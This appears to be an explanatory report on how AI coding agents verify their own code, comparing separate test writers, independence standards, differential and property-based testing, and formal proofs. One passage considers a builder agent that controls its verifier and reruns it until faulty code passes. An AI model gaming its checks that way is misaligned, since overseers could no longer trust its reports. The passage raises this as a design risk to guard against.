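Opus 5.5 repaired more of its failures when the message named the failing tests, fixing 44.5 percent in one round compared with 16.8 percent without the names. Repeating the message without the names for up to four rounds raised the repair rate to only 28.8 percent. But naming the tests also increased the share of rounds in which a repair broke something else, from 7.2 percent to 12.0 percent.

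In these experiments, the signal came from the developers' hidden tests, which an ordinary project doesn't have, so the researchers also sent false alarms on 100 chains. Opus 5.5 completed 69 chains with no signal and 76 with an accurate one. It completed 71 when one correct request in ten triggered a false alarm, and 67 when half did. The suites that models wrote from the specification rejected the correct program at least about half the time, so using them as the signal could cancel the benefit even if they caught every fault.

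## Giving the tests to a separate writer

A team that doesn't trust one agent to write both the code and its tests can give the tests to a separate writer. The simplest way is to open a new session with the same model and ask it to test the discount. The new session has no memory of writing `total > 100`, but it reads the same one-line request. If it opens the project's files to learn how to call `price`, it also reads the faulty line. The memory, model, request and code each matter for a different kind of shared error.

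### Five ways to be separate

| What the developer changes | Shared cause this removes | What code and tests can still share |
|---|---|---|
| The test writer starts in a fresh context | The builder's reasoning and earlier tests | The code, if the writer opens it, and the model's usual reading of the request |
| The test writer doesn't see the code | Expected results taken from a faulty program | The model's usual reading, and gaps in the request |
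| A different model writes the tests | Habits of one model | Habits common to many models, tasks that are hard for both, and gaps in the request |
| The test writer works from a different source of requirements | Errors and gaps in a single document | Misunderstandings that both sources contain |
| Nobody rewards the verifier for a pass | Pressure to weaken tests or overlook failures | Honest mistakes |

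Starting a new session doesn't hide the code if the developer pastes the program into it. Konstantinou and colleagues found that faulty code did about as much harm in a new session as in the model's own conversation.

Shared requirements are another source of correlated errors, and one that is easy to overlook. Suppose an agent expands the shop's request into a detailed plan and writes "orders over $100", which mistakenly excludes orders of exactly $100. If the programmer and the tester both work from the plan, the code will charge full price for a $100 order and the tests will expect it to, even if the two are different models and never see each other's work. The tester would have to read the shop's original request to notice the error.

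The last row concerns both who controls the verifier and what it is rewarded for. Sion and April argue that the builder's own control loop should not start, configure or stop the verifier. A builder with that control could rerun the verifier until the code passes. If the verifier catches a certain fault in 75 percent of runs, the chance that the fault gets through within three runs is 1 − 0.75³, or 58 percent. Rewarding the verifier for every failure it reports would encourage false alarms.

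### Rules for human teams

Engineers who make critical systems had rules about separate verification long before coding agents existed. One of the best known is IEEE 1012, a standard from the engineering association IEEE. The edition that IEEE (2005) published defines three kinds of independence:

- technical: the verifiers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem;
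- managerial: a separate organisation chooses what to test and how, and reports its findings without needing the developers' approval;
- financial: the developers don't control the verifiers' budget.

NASA uses the same three for its own critical software. IEEE (2025) has since published a newer edition of the standard.

Parts of the older text apply well to language models. IEEE warned that when a company verifies its own software, the verifiers may overlook an error because they share the assumptions or development environment that hid it from the developers. It also required verifiers to test any tools they shared with the developers, in case a fault in the tool masked a fault in the software. A model that writes both the code and the tests is arguably such a tool, although a team might claim the exemption for off-the-shelf tools with a long history of use.

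The same edition's treatment of separately built software was more optimistic. It suggested checking reused software against a prototype and noted that an error in the prototype could mask a similar error in the software. But it assumed that two independent sources would seldom make similar errors, an assumption that Knight and Leveson's experiment had called into question almost twenty years earlier.

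DO-178C is the guidance that regulators accept for aircraft software. According to Rapita Systems, a company that sells testing tools, software whose failure could be catastrophic must meet 71 objectives, 33 of them with independent verification. For software whose failure would be minor, the figures are 26 and 5.

LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a summary by another toolmaker, explains that the purpose of independence is to stop one misinterpretation from affecting both the design and its verification. DO-178C requires a different person or an equivalent tool, but not a different organisation. Where independence applies, the programmer may not write the tests for the low-level requirements, which describe the detailed design. The programmer may still write tests for the high-level requirements, because people usually develop those requirements together. That exception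 relies on colleagues who might notice a misreading, and a coding agent that interprets the shop's request alone has none.

### Two organisations, one model

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem argues that standards such as IEEE 1012 use organisational separation as a proxy for the statistical property that matters, which is whether the verifier tends to miss the faults that the builder tends to make. Two companies that satisfy the standard can still miss the same faults if both license the same model or adapt the same base model.

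Ghanem calls the things the builder and the tester share a "generative substrate" and divides it into six parts: the training data, the model's lineage, the training procedure and vendor, the surrounding tools and prompts, the method of checking, and the standard the software is checked against. Changing vendors changes the training procedure and some of the lineage, but it changes the training data much less, since vendors train on much of the same public code. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, which found security weaknesses in at least 62 percent of the programs and broadly the same errors from every model. Attackers could also plant harmful examples in public code and affect the builder and the tester at once.

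Human reviewers aren't automatically independent either. A reviewer who reads the model's verdict first may adopt its assumptions, so Ghanem recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the verdict.

The argument is theoretical, and Ghanem states what would refute it. If a model missed its own faults no more often than comparable faults from other sources, using the same model for code and tests would not matter in the way the paper predicts. If the vendor's name predicted shared errors well, companies could rely on it instead of measuring each pair of models. The comparison of four models' repairs described earlier found no clear sign that models were worse at catching their own errors, but it was small and did not test the models' expected results.

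### A verifier for three services

Sion and April measured what a fresh context, the code and a different model each contribute. They first tried 20 short programming exercises, but the builder solved 19, and the hidden tests for the other one required behaviour that its description didn't specify. So they switched to three small services, each with ten requirements, a reference implementation and a hidden test suite.

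The researchers wrote the first service, which handles documents and payments, and seeded 14 faults in it. To avoid relying only on faults of their own design, they had Mistral Medium 3.5 write a room-booking service with 17 faults and Qwen 3.7-Plus write an equipment-loan service with 15. Each fault was one local edit to the reference implementation, and the edited code passed a few basic tests but failed the hidden suite.

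Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times and wrote its own tests. Verifiers in fresh contexts then wrote tests in one or both of two phases. In the specification-first phase, the verifier received the specification and the name of the class to test, but no code. In the code-reading phase, it also read the builder's program and then received up to six mutants that its tests had missed. Verifiers that did both phases could not change their specification-first tests after seeing the code.

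Each percentage is the share of seeded faults that a set of tests detected. The last column includes every fault in every run, after the researchers corrected the test-runner defect described earlier.

| Test writer | Documents | Booking | Loans | Average | Corrected count, of 230 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% | 196 |
| Fresh Claude, specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% | 216 |
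| Fresh Claude, specification and code | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 219 |
| Fresh Claude, both phases | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% | 221 |
| GPT-5.5, both phases | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% | 200 |

Before the main runs, Sion and April registered two hypotheses. They predicted that the two-phase Claude verifier would detect more faults than the builder's tests, and that the Claude and GPT-5.5 verifiers would differ, without predicting which would be better. For the first, 11 faults favoured the verifier, one favoured the builder and 34 were ties. If neither had an advantage, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 1 would occur with probability:

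2 × (1 + 12) / 2¹² ≈ 0.006

The split was seven faults to none on the two services written by other models, although all seven came from the booking service. The second comparison favoured Claude over GPT-5.5 by 13 faults to none. Correcting the test runner changed neither conclusion.

The verifier did better mostly because it tested subtle rules that the builder had followed but not tested, such as the rule about payments' retry keys described earlier. The researchers had seeded one fault that broke this rule and another that broke a similar rule for the marker used to fetch the next page of results. The builder's tests caught these faults in none of ten chances, while the two-phase verifier caught them in six.

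Extra work, and not only the fresh context, could explain part of the difference, because the researchers did not ask the builder to spend the same effort on more tests in its original conversation. The verifier's only job was testing. Two-phase verification typically took about 126,000 tokens on top of what the builder had already used, and verification from the specification alone took about 67,000.

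### Why the code did no harm

Verifiers that read the code detected more faults than those that had only the specification, whereas in earlier experiments seeing faulty code made tests worse. The results probably differ because all 15 of the builder's programs were correct, so a verifier that took an expected result from the code would have got the right answer. The surviving mutants also revealed gaps in the verifier's tests.

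Sion and April conclude that the specification-first phase accounts for most of the fault detection. When verifiers did both phases, only the specification-first tests caught 27 of the 220 detected faults, counting each run separately. Only the code-reading tests caught another seven, and both sets caught the other 186. But the verifier could see its earlier tests when it read the code, so it had less reason to test the same behavior again. When the code-reading phase ran on its own, it detected more faults than the specification-first phase did.

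Developers still have a good reason to write tests from the specification first. They don't know in advance whether the code is correct, and if nobody can change the tests after reading the code, the expected results can't be copied from it.

The builder's tests were incomplete, and the verifiers filled some of the gaps. Because every program was correct, no program shared a misreading with its tests. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a fresh Claude session would repeat a misreading made by the session that wrote the code.

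In the original scoring, all 25 test suites for the loan service missed the same fault, whether Claude or GPT-5.5 had written them. The two models may share a blind spot, or the fault may simply be hard to find.

### Open questions and blocked releases

The specification-first verifiers could also report questions that the specification left open, and did so in 91 percent of runs. In the documents service, Sion and April had deliberately left five points undecided. Claude verifiers that started without the code asked about one of these, how to ignore upper and lower case outside basic English letters, in seven of ten runs, and in eight runs they asked whether an empty retry key was valid. The builder, the Claude verifier that started with the code, and GPT-5.5 asked about neither point. The code already implements some answer to every such question, so a verifier that reads it may be less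 likely to ask. None of the models asked whether an administrator could read everyone's documents.

False alarms were rare among individual tests but common among whole suites. If a company released a program only when it passed every test, the two-phase Claude tests would have blocked a correct program in eight of 15 runs, and the tests from either phase alone would have done so in six. Those figures are from after the researchers corrected a defect in the test runner. Before the correction, the two-phase tests would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. GPT-5.5's tests blocked none after the correction, but they also caught fewer faults.

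Checking the tests against the reference implementation didn't remove every false alarm. In two runs, tests that the reference passed still blocked the builder's correct program. These tests required the service to accept passwords containing characters that couldn't be encoded. The specification left open whether to accept such passwords, but the reference happened to accept them.

When a test failed, the builder received the input, the observed behaviour and the rule its program had supposedly broken, but not the test's code. This made it harder to write code that merely satisfied the test. The builder could also reject a failure report that contradicted the specification. In one run, it correctly blamed the test runner and left its program unchanged. No correct program became incorrect in any run. But a builder that had misread the specification could also reject a correct test. The study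 couldn't measure that risk because the builder never misread the specification.

### Slips and misreadings

Seeded faults resemble slips more than misreadings. Suppose an experimenter changes `>=` to `>` in the shop's correct function. A test writer that understands the rule expects a $100 order to cost $90, so its test catches the change. Now suppose a model writes `total > 100` because it misread the rule. The faulty line is the same, but a test writer that misread the rule in the same way expects the order to cost $100, so the program passes.

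A high detection rate on seeded faults can therefore overstate how well the tests protect a real project. Suppose the tests catch a share *d* of ordinary faults and none of the misreadings they have in common with the code. If those misreadings make up a share *s* of real faults, then:

*real detection rate* = (1 − *s*) × *d*

With *d* at 95.4 percent and *s* at 20 percent, the tests would catch only about 76 percent of real faults. The 20 percent is an assumption, since nobody has measured *s* for ordinary projects.

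Sion and April's choice of faults could also make the tests look better than they are. Every fault had to make the hidden tests fail, so the study excluded any fault that the writer of those tests had overlooked. The hidden tests covered only behaviour that the specification settled, so the study also excluded faults caused by ambiguity in the specification.

Across the three services, the builder's tests caught a median of 95.2 percent of automatic mutants, which are simpler artificial faults, compared with an average of 85.1 percent of the seeded faults, many of which involved subtle rules.

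### How a test harness can favour one model

Comparing test writers from different companies is difficult. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote tests for five Python modules, and a mutation testing tool listed the mutants its tests missed. A critic model, either Claude Sonnet 5 again or GPT-5.6-terra, then wrote tests aimed at those mutants.

GPT's large initial lead over Claude came at least partly from a flaw in the experiment's software, or harness. The tests in GPT's first runs caught 217 mutants that the tests in Claude's runs missed, and Claude's caught none that GPT's missed. But the harness cut off Claude's replies at 16,000 tokens and rejected the incomplete ones, while it set no such limit for GPT, which wrote much shorter replies. After the researcher fixed this and repeated the affected runs, GPT led by only five mutants, which could easily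 have been chance. On one module, its lead fell from 32 mutants to none. The other 185 mutants came from a module that the researcher had to exclude because its repeated Claude run kept failing, so the correction doesn't prove that the models were equal there.

Each critic also started from a different set of tests. Five sets that Claude wrote for the same module caught between 29 and 45 of its 69 mutants, so a critic could look better just because it started from better tests. In a second experiment, both critics continued from the same saved tests, with five starting sets for each of four modules.

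This design measures the effect of the critic itself. Claude caught an average of 78 percent of the mutants that its own first tests had missed, with an uncertainty range of 59 to 94 percent. The first tests evidently missed most of these through oversight, since the same model could catch them when told where to look. As in Sion and April's study, the faults were artificial. The harness also discarded every test that failed on the existing code, so the process could not expose a misreading already in the program.

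GPT caught another 17.8 percentage points of the mutants, with a range of 4 to 35. More than half of its extra mutants came from one run in which the harness rejected one of Claude's replies for its format and another for reaching a new limit of 32,000 tokens. Without that run, GPT's advantage was 12.9 points. The best evidence of a real difference in ability comes from a module with ten remaining mutants. Claude stopped after catching five of them every time, even when the harness accepted all its replies, while GPT caught all ten in four of the five runs.

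### Choosing the second model

In one study, Claude tested Claude's programs better than GPT-5.5 did, but in the other, GPT-5.6-terra improved Claude's tests more than Claude did. Neither study isolates the value of using a different model, because each compares only one pair of models, whose abilities may differ. Effort also differed in the first study, where GPT-5.5 typically used about 70,000 tokens as a verifier, compared with 126,000 for Claude.

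A different model helps only if its tests miss fewer of the builder's faults than the builder's own tests do. Suppose the builder's tests miss 30 percent of the faults in its own code and 20 percent of comparable faults in other models' code. A different model whose tests miss 25 percent of the builder's faults would be an improvement, but one whose tests miss 40 percent would be worse, even if it shared none of the builder's habits. So far, there is stronger evidence that a test writer's ability matters than that its difference from the builder does. This favours choosing a strong test writer first and using difference from the builder to decide between models of similar ability.

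A team can also run tests from both models, so that only faults missed by both get through, but it then has to deal with false alarms from both. The benefit depends on whether the second model catches faults that the first misses. In Sion and April's study, GPT-5.5's detection rate was no higher than the two-phase Claude verifier's for any seeded fault, so adding its tests would probably have gained little. A second provider may still be cheaper. In the test-hardening experiment, the GPT critic cost $2.01 for all 20 runs and the Claude critic cost $11.14, mainly because Claude wrote nearly seven times as much text.

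A team could compare candidate test writers using faults that its earlier tests missed. When a customer reports such a fault, the team can save the original request, the faulty program and the repaired version. Each candidate then writes tests from the request in a fresh context, and the team counts how many of the saved faults the tests catch and how often they reject the repaired programs.

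## Taking expected results from outside the model

The shop's old till may already charge the right price for a $100 order, and the owner probably knows that price. A test that takes its expected result from either source can expose a misreading even if every model involved shares it.

### An older or rival program

Differential testing means running two programs on the same inputs and comparing their outputs. If the old till charges $90 for a $100 order and the new function charges $100, the comparison exposes the fault without anyone working out the price by hand. A computer can compare the two on every whole-cent amount up to $1,000 in seconds. The till's programmer settled its prices before the model saw the request, so the model's misreading of the request can't have affected them.

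The method suits cases where behaviour must stay the same, such as the software upgrades in Chen and colleagues' experiment. It works less well when behaviour is meant to change. Suppose the old till charges full price for everything and the shop now introduces the discount. The two programs should differ on every order of $100 or more, but the faulty function differs from the old till only above $100. A model that reads the rule as "more than $100" will accept this result as correct and miss the fault, because both programs charge $100 for a $100 order.

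A rival product can also serve as the second program. Hickey (2026), in *Jas*, notes that differential testing has had its most prominent success with compilers, which translate source code into a form a computer can run, because several independent ones already exist. A shop's pricing rules have no independent implementation to compare against.

### Several versions written by AI

Hickey's project explored whether AI could write the missing rival implementations. Working alone for an estimated 120 to 160 hours, Hickey used Claude to build five versions of a drawing program from one 23,000-line specification. Four were full desktop or web applications, in Rust, Swift, OCaml and Python, and the fifth was a simpler browser version. Hickey then followed the same numbered steps in each version and compared the results.

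One difference was in the colour sliders. Grey has no hue, so when a user drags a green's saturation down to zero, the program must either keep the old hue or reset it. The OCaml and Swift versions kept it, but the Python and Rust versions reset it to zero, which is red, so raising the saturation again turned the green into red. The specification had left the point open, and Hickey changed it to require every version to keep the hue.

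A similar gap affected the sliders for printing inks. When the black ink reached 100 percent, three of the four full versions discarded the values of the other inks, and the fourth kept them. Hickey decided that the fourth was right, so a majority vote would have chosen the wrong behaviour. Differential testing can expose such a gap even if only one version differs, but a person must then decide which behaviour is correct.

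Comparing versions can't reveal a fault that all of them contain, and Hickey's five versions could have shared faults for several reasons. They had the same specification, and Claude models with much the same training wrote most of the code. The component that turns the specification into a working program was first written in Python, and Hickey reused or translated it for the other versions. Hickey acknowledges that the shared specification and training make the versions less independent, but argues that different languages and display systems add variety. The case study describes only the differences Hickey found, so it can't show how many faults all five versions shared.

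### Properties and relations

A tester who doesn't know the right output may still know something about it. Whatever list a sorting function receives, its output should be in ascending order and contain the same elements as the input. Property-based testing generates many random inputs and checks such a property on each. For a program *f*, a property *P* and the set of valid inputs *X*, the aim is to check that:

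*P(x, f(x))* is true for every *x* in *X*

A property usually constrains a function's output less than an exact expected result does. *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (Vikram, Sunshine and Lemieux, 2023) gives an example that checks only whether a sorting function's output is in order. A faulty function that always returned an empty list would pass. The example also generates only non-empty lists as input.

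Metamorphic testing checks how the outputs of two or more runs relate to each other. In the shop's case, doubling an order that already qualifies for the discount should double its price. The faulty function fails this test because it charges $100 for a $100 order and $180 for a $200 order. The tester doesn't need to know the correct price of either order, but does need to know which orders qualify. A model that interprets the rule as "more than $100" will only double orders above $100, and the faulty function passes the test for those orders.

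A property can also be wrong, like the rule about Roman numerals that a model invented in Haeri and Ghelichi's study. The shop's correct program violates the plausible property that a larger order never costs less, because it charges $99 for a $99 order and $90 for a $100 order.

Documentation written by people can supply properties that don't depend on the model's reading of a new request. Vikram and colleagues had three models write tests from the documentation for 40 functions in Python libraries. GPT-4 did best, but it wrote correct tests for only 21 percent of the documented properties. Current models would probably do better. For a new program, however, the same model may also have written the documentation.

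### Whether easier checks make independent errors

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A program that splits a number into prime factors needs a search method, while a test only has to multiply the factors and compare the product with the original number. If the program returns a single 2 when given 4, the test fails because the product is 2 instead of 4.

The Property-Generated Solver, which researchers first described in June 2025, relies on this difference. In the version that He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PGS*, describe, one model instance, the Generator, writes a program. Another, the Tester, works in a loop:

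1. It derives five properties from the problem description and turns them into executable checks.
2. It discards any check that contradicts the examples published with the problem.
3. It generates 64 inputs and runs the program on them with the checks built in.
4. It picks the shortest input that violates a property, and sends the Generator that input, the program's output and the property.

The Generator revises the program, and the loop repeats up to five times. With DeepSeek-R1-32B in both roles, the method raised the share of LiveCodeBench problems solved from 64.4 to 76.5 percent.

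He and colleagues claim that this breaks a "cycle of self-deception", in which the test writer has the same biases as the code writer. Their main evidence comes from 100 LiveCodeBench problems. They counted how often the model wrote a correct program, and how often it wrote a property check that distinguished right solutions from wrong ones.

| Problems | Correct program | Correct check | Correct check after filtering |
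|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (32) | 29 | 30 | 31 |
| Medium (34) | 23 | 31 | 32 |
| Hard (34) | 11 | 26 | 30 |
| All (100) | 63 | 87 | 93 |

The model was more accurate in verification (87.0 percent) than in code generation (63.0 percent), but its errors in the two tasks could still be correlated. It failed to write a correct program for 37 problems and a correct check for 13, and the paper doesn't report how many problems were in both groups. If the failures were independent, about 4.8 problems would be expected in both. If they were independent only within each level of difficulty, the expected number would be 6.6, because both kinds of failure were most common on hard problems. At worst, all 13 could be among the 37, and the check would then fail for 35 percent of the problems with wrong programs, compared with 13 percent if the failures were independent.

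Even that worst case is fairly good, so easier checking can limit the harm from correlated errors without removing the correlation. But the paper also found that, before any repairs, 25.3 percent of the model's LiveCodeBench programs gave wrong answers without any warning. Adding the property checks only reduced this to 12.6 percent, so about half of these faults still went unnoticed. Those programs may not have violated any of the properties the model generated, or their checks may have contained the same misunderstanding as the code.

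He and colleagues also tried other models as the Tester. Qwen2.5-Coder solves only 31.8 percent of LiveCodeBench problems by itself, but DeepSeek solved 74.9 percent with Qwen2.5-Coder's checks, nearly as many as with its own. This is good evidence that a model that is weak at programming can write useful checks. It is weaker evidence against a shared bias, because Qwen2.5-Coder may have lacked DeepSeek's blind spots but been worse at testing in other ways.

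Some of the improvement came from outside the models. When the researchers added the method's components one at a time, generating properties raised the success rate by 1.3 percentage points, and discarding those that contradicted the published examples raised it by another 3.1. The expected results in those examples came with the problems, and so did those in the examples researchers used to filter programs before ranking them.

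### One answer from the owner

The shop's owner could supply such an example, but people often don't know which examples a programmer needs. A model can propose them instead. TiCoder, a tool described in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2022), has a model write several programs and tests, then shows the user one test at a time.

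One request is for a function that returns true if a text contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore. It is unclear whether there may be more than two sequences, so TiCoder asks whether "aa_bb_cc" should return true. If the user answers no, it discards every program that returns true for this text. It might then ask about "aa_bb", and if the user answers yes, it discards the programs that return false. If the user replies that a test makes no sense, for instance because its input is invalid, TiCoder discards nothing.

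One answer from the owner can override a majority of the programs. In the earlier example, six of ten programs got the discount wrong, and every ranking rule chose one of the six. If the owner rejects a test that expects a $100 order to cost $100, only the four correct programs remain. Asking about a $50 order would not have helped, because all ten programs give the same price for it.

With OpenAI's Codex model, asking the user one question raised the share of MBPP exercises for which the first program was correct by 22 percentage points, and asking five questions raised it by 38. On HumanEval, the gains were 25 and 54 points. The researchers simulated the user, so these figures don't account for real people who misunderstand a question or approve a plausible mistake. Current models are much stronger than Codex, so they have less room for such large gains.

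The owner's answer comes from outside the model, but the model still chooses the question. If it never asks about an order of exactly $100, the owner will confirm a series of correct prices and the fault will remain. When all the programs share the same misreading, the owner's answer about $100 would rule out every one of them. But ClarifyGPT would never ask about $100 in that case, because it asks only when its programs disagree.

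### What a proof settles

In formal verification, a programmer or model states a property in precise logical terms, and a computer checks a proof that the program satisfies it. The proof covers every input in the stated range, so finding a fault doesn't depend on someone testing the right input. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing these proofs is an ideal task for language models, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small conventional program, so it doesn't share the model's mistakes.

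The model can still make a mistake in the property. Here is a specification of the shop's function in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```
method Price(total: real) returns (cost: real)
  ensures total > 100.0 ==> cost == total * 0.9
  ensures total <= 100.0 ==> cost == total
```

Each `ensures` line is a postcondition, which must be true when the method finishes, and the arrow means "implies". The faulty function satisfies both lines for every possible order, so Dafny would accept it with a valid proof even though the shop overcharges for a $100 order. *VERINA* (2025) reports a real mistake of this kind, in which a model wrote a formal condition requiring a number *k* to be less than the number of distinct elements in a list, although *k* could also equal it.

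Some properties leave little room for such misreadings because they apply to almost any program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions when the code starts from any of 239 entry points. These came from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs and watch for failures. The proofs cover inputs smaller than 64 megabytes on a modelled processor and operating system.

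In the process, Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. But a function that charges $100 instead of $90 doesn't crash, so this kind of proof would not expose the error. Proving that results are correct requires a more specific source. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a data compression format, follows the published standard. The standard comes from outside the model, although someone still has to translate its text into logic correctly.

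### Wrong and weak specifications

Models often get that translation wrong. A specification can reject correct behaviour, require incorrect behaviour, or be so weak that faulty programs satisfy it. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a model's specification for a function that swaps a letter's case. It covered only lowercase letters and allowed the result to be any capital letter, so "a" could become "Q". The verifier accepted this specification, just as it would accept one that requires nothing.

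Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to repeat an earlier method for generating Python programs through Dafny. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs for HumanEval, but 94.7 percent of those had no postcondition. For these, Dafny had checked basic matters, such as whether the programs would finish, but not whether their answers were right. The example in the method's prompt had no postcondition either, so the result is more a warning about the word "verified" than a measure of the model's ability.

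The researchers' own method requires every component to have a postcondition linked to a separate specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5 percent) failed hidden tests for one set of Rust exercises, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.8 percent) for another. Some of these failures may have come from translating the programs into Rust or from errors in the tests. In the paper's example of a weak specification, a function should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only a result of zero or more. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 therefore passes verification.

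Faulty code can mislead models when they write specifications, as it does when they write tests. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models a description and a C program without saying whether the program was correct. The table covers the 903 faulty programs. The last two columns show cases where the faulty program passed verification, either because the specification followed the code's mistake or because it was too weak.

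| Model | Faithful to the description | Followed the faulty code | Too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 222 (24.6%) | 48 | 35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 235 (26.0%) | 27 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 219 (24.3%) | 36 | 33 |

The other specifications had syntax errors, were wrong in some other way or couldn't be classified. The automatic procedure that sorted them agreed only moderately with human judgement. It couldn't classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications, so that model's true share of faithful ones may be higher. The researchers also turned off the models' extended reasoning, which probably made the results worse.

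Successful verification was still informative, occurring for 18.5 percent of the correct programs and 6.8 percent of the faulty ones. If 20 percent of all programs were faulty, the earlier formula gives a fault rate of 8.5 percent among those that passed. But more than four-fifths of the correct programs failed verification, often because the verifier couldn't complete the proof. Correct programs passed more often, 22.7 percent of the time, when the models saw only the code. A specification that restates the code is easier to prove, but it would also repeat any fault in the code.

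Tests can expose bad specifications. The 2026 study *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote postconditions that were too weak or too strong. The programs passed verification, but test assertions revealed the errors. Even with a proof that the shop's function satisfies its specification, it is therefore still useful to test one $100 order, as long as the expected result of $90 comes from the shop.

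### What each source costs

An old program is easy to run, and most of the work is deciding which differences from its output matter. Hickey spent more of the remaining time on manual testing than on writing the specification or the individual versions. Comparing the first two versions revealed most of the gaps in the specification, and Hickey thinks three or four versions would have given most of the benefit.

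Using properties mainly takes more computing. The Property-Generated Solver used about 1.6 times as many tokens per round as a simple repair method, but it solved more problems in two rounds than that method did in five. Asking for human answers takes people's attention. TiCoder found a test that matched the user's intention in 87 percent of MBPP exercises, with an average of 1.7 questions. That small burden for one function becomes large when an application has thousands of them.

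Proof used to take far more work than the other options. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes that the correctness proofs for CompCert, a verified compiler, take eight times as many lines as the compiler. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries run to 180 million lines. A computer checks the proofs, so nobody has to read them, but somebody still has to read the property being proved. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the specification, the model of the system and the assumptions.

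For some software, no outside source is readily available. The look and timing of an interface are hard to express as properties, so Hickey had to inspect the drawing program by eye. Business rules are also difficult. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs, which violate the often unwritten rules for how software should work, rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. If the shop starts a loyalty scheme, it has no old program to compare with and no published standard to follow. Only the owner can decide whether a customer who returns an order should lose the points, and may not have thought about it yet.
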